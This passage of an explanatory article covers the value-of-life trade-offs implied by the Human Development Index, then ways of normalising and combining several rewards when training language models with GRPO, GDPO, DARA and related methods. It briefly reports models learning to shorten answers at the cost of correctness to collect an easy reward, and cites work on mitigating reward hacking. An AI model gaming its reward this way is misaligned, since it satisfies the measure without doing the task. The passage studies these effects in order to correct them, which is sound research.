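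dollars per year of life = *y* ln(*y*/100) / (*L* − 20).

For Kuwait this is 56,612 × 6.339 / 60.4, or about $5,940. For Benin it is 3,806 × 3.639 / 40.8, or about $340. Both figures are annual income per head and apply to small changes.

The economist Martin Ravallion, then the World Bank's director of research, centred his criticism of the index on its trade-offs. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he argues that nobody can properly assess or use such an index without knowing them. He found that the implied value of an extra year of life in the 2010 version ranged from 51 cents in Zimbabwe to almost $9,000 in the richest countries.

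Zimbabwe's figure was so low because its average income was barely above the minimum in that year's formula. Its income score was therefore close to zero, and a few extra cents raised it by a large proportion. The same thing can happen with today's end points. In a country with an income of $110 a head and a life expectancy of 50, a year of life would be worth 35 cents. With an ordinary average, a year of life would be worth 10.2 per cent of income per head in every country below the cap, which is about $11 in this example.

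The geometric mean makes much less difference for countries well above the minimum. It lowers the value of a year of life expectancy in Benin from $388 to $340 and raises it in Kuwait from $5,766 to $5,940. Ravallion found that the revision greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones. This reduction is therefore most serious for the very poorest countries.

He also warned that a poor country could improve its score with modest economic growth even if its life expectancy fell. If Benin's life expectancy fell by a year, its income would have to rise by about $364 to keep the index where it was, which would take a little over three years at 3 per cent annual growth.

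For a country with an income just below the $75,000 cap and a life expectancy of 83, the rate is about $7,900 per year of life. Above the cap, extra income doesn't raise the index, so it can't make up for any loss of life expectancy.

By contrast, Ravallion thinks the index values schooling far too highly, at many times its economic returns. By the same method, one more year of average adult schooling is worth about $1,170 in Benin, or 31 per cent of average income. A defender can reply that UNDP values knowledge for its own sake, which supports a value above the economic return but doesn't explain why it should be this high.

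### Replies and other formulas

Francisco Rodríguez, one of the economists behind the 2010 revision, defended it by arguing that monetary trade-offs were irrelevant to the index and that calculating them was "incorrect". Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, found this puzzling, because Rodríguez also agreed that the old index was flawed because it assumed constant trade-offs. If that was a reason to change the formula, it is hard to justify ignoring the trade-offs in the new one.

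One more year of life expectancy adds nearly the same amount to the index in Benin (about 0.0042) as in Kuwait (about 0.0047), which is a better reply to the suggestion that the index places a low value on life in poor countries. The dollar values differ so much because a dollar adds about 16 times as much to the index in Benin as in Kuwait. Anyone who thinks money matters more to the poor should expect such a gap. As a share of income, a year of life is worth 9 per cent in Benin and 10.5 per cent in Kuwait.

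This reply doesn't explain why an extra year of life should add even slightly less in the country where lives are shorter. It also fails near the minimum income, where the value of an extra year falls almost to zero even when measured as a share of income.

Ravallion proposed replacing the formula with one of a family developed by the economist Satya Chakravarty in 2003. These indices raise each score to a power *r* between 0 and 1 and then take an ordinary average:

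(health<sup>*r*</sup> + education<sup>*r*</sup> + income<sup>*r*</sup>) / 3.

The power gives every dimension diminishing returns, and a score near zero on one dimension no longer makes the whole index very low. *A reconsideration of the tradeoffs in the new human development index* uses the idea of imperfect trade-offs to derive an index that always ranks countries in the same order as Chakravarty's.

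Suppose *r* is one half and income enters without a logarithm, since the power already gives it diminishing returns. A year of life is then worth about $320 in Benin and $1,040 in Kuwait, a ratio of about three instead of 17. But four countries now rank in order of income, with Brunei at 0.918, Kuwait at 0.889, Türkiye at 0.837 and Georgia at 0.795.

*The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* identifies the general form of this conflict. Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs, while UNDP's index produces more sensible rankings. The paper traces both problems to particular axioms and shows how to build an index without them. In the calculation for these countries, both problems have the same source. A square root flattens high incomes less than a logarithm does, so an extra dollar in Kuwait adds more to the index. It then takes fewer dollars to match a year of life,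 but Kuwait's high income also lifts it further up the ranking.

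## How are rewards with different ranges combined when language models are trained?

UNDP can set its end points in advance because national averages change slowly. A language model's scores can change completely during a single training run, so its developers also have to decide whether to adjust the scales as the scores change.

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to prompts, and a program or another model gives each answer a number called a reward. The training algorithm then makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Developers often use several rewards at once, such as separate ones for correctness, length and format.

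A common algorithm for training language models is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples several answers to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage equal to its standard score within that group (its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation).

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. *Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) explains that the model learns nothing from a prompt if all its answers to that prompt get the same reward, because every advantage is then zero.

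Developers who use several rewards have usually added them up and calculated the advantages from the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) question that practice in *GDPO*. In one of their tasks, the model calls software tools to meet a user's request. A format reward is 1 if the answer has the required structure and 0 if not. A correctness reward, which ranges from −3 to 3, measures how well the tool names and parameters match a reference answer. Two answers can therefore differ by up to 6 on correctness but by at most 1 on format.

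### Normalising before or after adding

Dividing the total by its standard deviation doesn't correct this imbalance, because it divides both rewards by the same number. Liu and colleagues' alternative, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), calculates a separate advantage for each reward and adds them. It then rescales the sums over the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow as developers add rewards.

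Here are both calculations for four imaginary answers to one prompt, leaving out GDPO's final step:

| Answer | Format | Correctness | Total | Advantage, adding first (GRPO) | Advantage, normalising first (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.479 |
| Second | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.707 | 0.296 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.707 | 1.253 |
| Fourth | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1.414 | −2.028 |

GRPO favours the second answer, while GDPO favours the first. The right format is worth 1 point of correctness under GRPO and about 2.2 points under GDPO, though the GDPO figure depends on the set of answers. If the council's three projects were answers to a prompt, GRPO would favour B and GDPO would favour C.

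Adding the rewards before normalising them can also hide differences between groups. Suppose a group has two answers, each scored on two rewards that are either 0 or 1. GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.7071 and 0.7071 whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, although the better answer earns both rewards in the second case. GDPO gives the better answer an advantage of 0.7071 in the first case and 1.4142 in the second.

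Liu and colleagues also give an example with three answers, where the first two earn one reward and the third earns the other. Each answer's total is 1, so GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages for the two rewards cancel exactly, although Liu and colleagues say GDPO would produce non-zero advantages.

The idea of normalising each reward has several origins. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reweights rewards by their variances, and *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) proposes per-reward normalisation under another name. An older method, Pop-Art (2016), adaptively rescales a model's value predictions during training. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) note in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* that Pop-Art deals with differences in scale but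 not with conflicts between rewards.

### How much does GDPO help?

Liu and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models on the tool-calling task for 100 steps, with four answers per question. They then tested the models on a public benchmark of tool use. These are the averages over five runs for the model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Training method | Accuracy | Answers in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
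| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With 3 billion parameters, GDPO's lead shrank to 1.7 percentage points on accuracy and 0.6 on format.

Some developers leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. This distinguishes a group with totals of 0 and 1 from one with totals of 0 and 2, since the advantages become ±0.5 and ±1. But the model trained this way never learned the format. A likely reason is that the division magnifies format differences in groups where all the answers are equally correct. Without it, those differences stay small compared with correctness differences of several points in other groups.

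In a second experiment, models trained on mathematical problems with a correctness reward of 0 or 1 and a length reward of 1 for answers of up to 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The two rewards had the same range, so any benefit from GDPO had to come from differences in their spread. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten and less accurate in four, with one tie. Its largest gain in accuracy was on AIME, a set of competition problems, where the smallest model scored 29.4 per cent with GDPO and 23.1 per cent with GRPO. That model had scored 29.8 per cent before training, so GDPO left its score almost unchanged while GRPO lowered it.

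A third experiment, on programming, used separate rewards for passing tests, keeping answers short and avoiding crashes. With all three rewards, the methods' programs passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's programs crashed less often and fewer of its answers were too long.

*Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compared GDPO and GRPO again. GDPO did better on tool calling. When the smaller model was trained with GDPO, 97 per cent of its answers were in the correct format, compared with 81 per cent with GRPO. But in mathematics, GRPO's average accuracy after 50 steps was higher for all three models, by 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points. This is compatible with the results of Liu and colleagues, who trained for 500 steps and saw GRPO's correctness start to fall after about 400. Still, GDPO's advantage is clearer when the rewards have different ranges than when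 both are 0 or 1.

### When changing the weights doesn't work

In the mathematics experiment, models learned within about 100 training steps to write short answers, often at the expense of correctness. Liu and colleagues tried to prevent this by lowering the weight on length while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Length weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by no more than 1.3 percentage points with either method, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

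The weights determine how much of one reward is worth giving up for more of another, so they matter only when the model has to make that trade. Shortening an answer is far easier than solving a harder problem, so a model can learn to give shorter answers even when the length reward has a low weight.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, taken from earlier work, is to give the easy reward only when the answer has also earned the hard one. They call this conditioning. A wrong answer gets 0 however short it is, a correct but overlong answer gets 1, and a correct short answer gets 2. Each step up raises one reward without lowering the other, so no choice of units or positive weights can reverse the order.

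These are the AIME results for a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Training | Accuracy | Overlong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Some of the gain in accuracy may come from letting the model write longer answers. But that can't explain GDPO's lead over GRPO with the conditioned reward, because GDPO's answers were less often too long. Lowering the weight on the conditioned reward made overlong answers steadily more common, as expected.

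*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training runs, recommends conditioning instead of GDPO. It reports four runs with versions of GDPO, none of which beat a baseline that used a single combined reward. These runs are weak evidence against GDPO, since only one used the original method and another ran out of memory.

Other developers combine normalisation with a priority for the main reward. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) normalises a main and a secondary reward separately, then prevents the secondary reward from lifting an answer with a poor main reward above one with a good main reward. For mathematics, *ORPG* (2026) compares the lengths of correct answers only, and ignores length when every answer to a prompt is wrong.

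### Rewards that rarely vary

Normalising each reward still doesn't give all rewards an equal say over a whole batch. Zheng and colleagues measure a reward's influence by adding up its squared advantages, a total they call its energy. Within one prompt's group of *G* answers, normalisation makes the squares add up to *G* − 1 if the reward varies at all, and to 0 if it doesn't. Over a batch of *B* prompts,

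energy = *B* × (share of prompts on which the reward varies) × (*G* − 1).

Suppose the model writes four independent answers to each prompt. A reward that it earns half the time will vary among the four answers on 87.5 per cent of prompts (1 − 0.5<sup>4</sup> − 0.5<sup>4</sup>). A reward that it earns 95 per cent of the time will vary on about 18.5 per cent. GDPO therefore gives the first reward about 4.7 times as much energy as the second.

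Zheng and colleagues' method, density-aware reward aggregation (DARA), multiplies each reward's advantages by

√(largest share for any reward / this reward's share),

up to a cap. The square root is there because doubling an advantage quadruples its energy. In the example, the multiplier for the second reward is √4.7, or about 2.2. In effect, GDPO equalises variance within each prompt, while DARA equalises it over the whole batch. A second version of DARA applies the multiplier only to positive advantages, to avoid punishing correct answers more heavily for being too long.

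On the tool-calling task, the median format reward reached 0.8 after 14 to 15 steps with DARA, compared with 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO. After 100 steps, DARA and GDPO had similar results. The smaller model's accuracy was 50.6 or 51.2 per cent with DARA, depending on the version, and 50.4 per cent with GDPO. In mathematics, two models took 50 to 66 steps with DARA to keep 99 per cent of their answers within the length limit, compared with 111 and 142 steps with GDPO.

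This speed can reduce accuracy. After 50 steps, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 57.5 per cent accuracy with GDPO and 56.0 per cent with the standard version of DARA. The version of DARA that amplifies only positive advantages scored 58.3 per cent, but more of its answers exceeded the limit.

When a reward stops varying because the model almost always earns it, DARA pushes the model to correct its last few failures. Developers who care more about correctness may want the opposite. Zheng and colleagues describe another method, SA-MRPO, that lowers a reward's weight as it approaches its maximum, so it only works for rewards that have a maximum. A third method, DVAO, multiplies each normalised reward by its standard deviation in the group. This cancels GDPO's division by that standard deviation, so DVAO ranks the answers to a prompt in the same order as a weighted sum of the raw rewards.

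Correlated rewards can also get too much influence. If two format checks always agree, GDPO counts the same information twice. Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, remove the correlation before adding. With two rewards, their method earned less reward in training than GDPO, possibly because they also replaced GDPO's per-prompt normalisation with normalisation over the batch. Removing correlations can also give a raw reward a negative weight.

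### One common scale, or scales fixed in advance

Munn and colleagues argue against separate scales. Their robots learn from many rewards and penalties, whose relative sizes their designers choose. In one running task, for example, the reward for long strides has a multiplier of 250 and the reward for saving energy has a multiplier of 5. Normalising each reward separately would remove these ratios, so Munn and colleagues divide them all by one number:

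(advantage on one reward − its mean) / standard deviation of the summed advantages.

The sum then has a variance of 1, and the trade-offs between the rewards stay as the designers set them. *CorrGRPO* (2026) also keeps the raw total for language models and changes only what GRPO divides it by. If nobody chose the sizes of the rewards carefully, though, dividing them all by the same number keeps whatever trade-offs their units imply.

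Munn and colleagues' full method beat standard training on 10 of 13 benchmark tasks. The method puts rewards on a common scale, but it also changes how the robot learns from conflicting rewards, so the result doesn't show that a common scale is better than separate ones.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, give each reward its own scale, which they fix before training. Their medical model learns from rules that score 0 or 1 and from reward models that give continuous scores. To set the scales, they have the starting model answer a set of questions and record each reward's mean and standard deviation. They use these values throughout training because, they argue, updating them would shift the target as the model changed.

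They also limit every score to between −5 and 5, which matters for rules that the starting model rarely satisfies. If it satisfies a rule 1 per cent of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so a success is almost 10 standard deviations above the mean and the limit cuts its score to 5. For a rule that the model satisfies half the time, success and failure are only 2 standard deviations apart.

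Xu and colleagues first tried to make every reward contribute equally to the total by adjusting the weights during training. The result was unstable. When the model learned an easy skill such as formatting, the algorithm cut the weight on it, the model forgot the skill, and the weight rose again. Some rarer skills collapsed.

This is a warning about weights that keep changing, but it is weaker evidence about equal influence. Xu and colleagues equalised the rewards' average contributions, but GRPO subtracts the average, so it doesn't affect which answer GRPO favours. They later raised the weights on rewards that were far below their targets or where the model seemed unsafe, and lowered them on rewards that overlapped. In a blind review of 100 hard cases, doctors found 9 severe errors with this method and 21 with equal contributions.

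### Small differences and noise

Normalising within each prompt can exaggerate small differences, as range normalisation does when the council's projects are nearly equal. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) considers eight answers, seven with the same reward and one slightly higher. However small the difference, the best answer gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, the same as if one answer were right and seven wrong. Dividing by the spread of the whole batch instead avoids magnifying small differences in this way.

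The problem is worse when rewards are noisy. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the error in GRPO's update for a prompt has a minimum size inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. Halving the standard deviation therefore quadruples this minimum, if nothing else changes. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested training without dividing by the standard deviation, using a reward model that predicts human preferences. The model's answers became better and more varied. The division made little difference when the rewards were free of noise.

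Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify one prompt's rewards much more than another's, mainly when the rewards are continuous. With eight answers per prompt and a reward of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is between 0.354 and 0.535 whenever the reward varies, so the division magnifies every such prompt by a similar amount. For continuous rewards, a simple safeguard is to skip the division when the spread is close to zero, as *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) does.

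### Rewards with no upper limit

The experiments by Liu, Zheng and their colleagues used only bounded rewards. The most common unbounded reward comes from a preference model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. In the usual design, called a Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone prefers one answer to another is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>),

where *d* is the first answer's score minus the second's. Only differences between scores matter, so the scale has no natural zero and no limit in either direction.

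*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combines a score of this kind with a checklist of 0s and 1s for how faithfully an image matches its description. A plain weighted sum often performed badly. Training on either reward alone made the other worse. GDPO improved both, and it raised faithfulness by more than the 6.8 per cent gained from training on faithfulness alone.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation limits the effect of an unbounded score, because no advantage on one reward can exceed (*G* − 1)/√*G*, which is 1.5 for four answers and 3.75 for sixteen. But an outlier can still shrink the differences between the other scores. If a preference model scores three answers at 1, 2 and 3 and wrongly gives a fourth 100, their advantages are −0.52, −0.50, −0.48 and 1.50. The language model then learns almost nothing about which of the first three is best.

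*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that noisy or extreme scores can make training unstable. With a 7-billion-parameter preference model, reshaping the rewards and making two other changes extended stable training from 350 steps to 950. With a more reliable 72-billion-parameter model, training was stable without these changes, and the results were as good or slightly better.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) bounds the score with the Bradley–Terry formula, where *d* is the answer's lead over a reference answer. The new reward is the predicted probability that a person would prefer the answer to the reference. This saturating function is less arbitrary than most because its curve and unit come from the preference model, although someone still has to choose the reference. A lead of 2 points gives a reward of 0.88, a lead of 5 gives 0.993 and a lead of 10 gives 0.99995,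 so training does little to push the language model towards extreme scores.

Developers can also rescale a score without knowing its limits by comparing it with others in the batch. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) found that this gave similar results to range normalisation, which requires knowing each reward's range in advance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method that uses only the ranking of the answers, on the grounds that preference models learn from comparisons and the sizes of their scores may mean nothing.

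*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) avoids unbounded scores. A judge compares every pair of answers to a prompt on one criterion, and each answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Like a rank, this reward has fixed limits but doesn't measure how much better one answer is than another.
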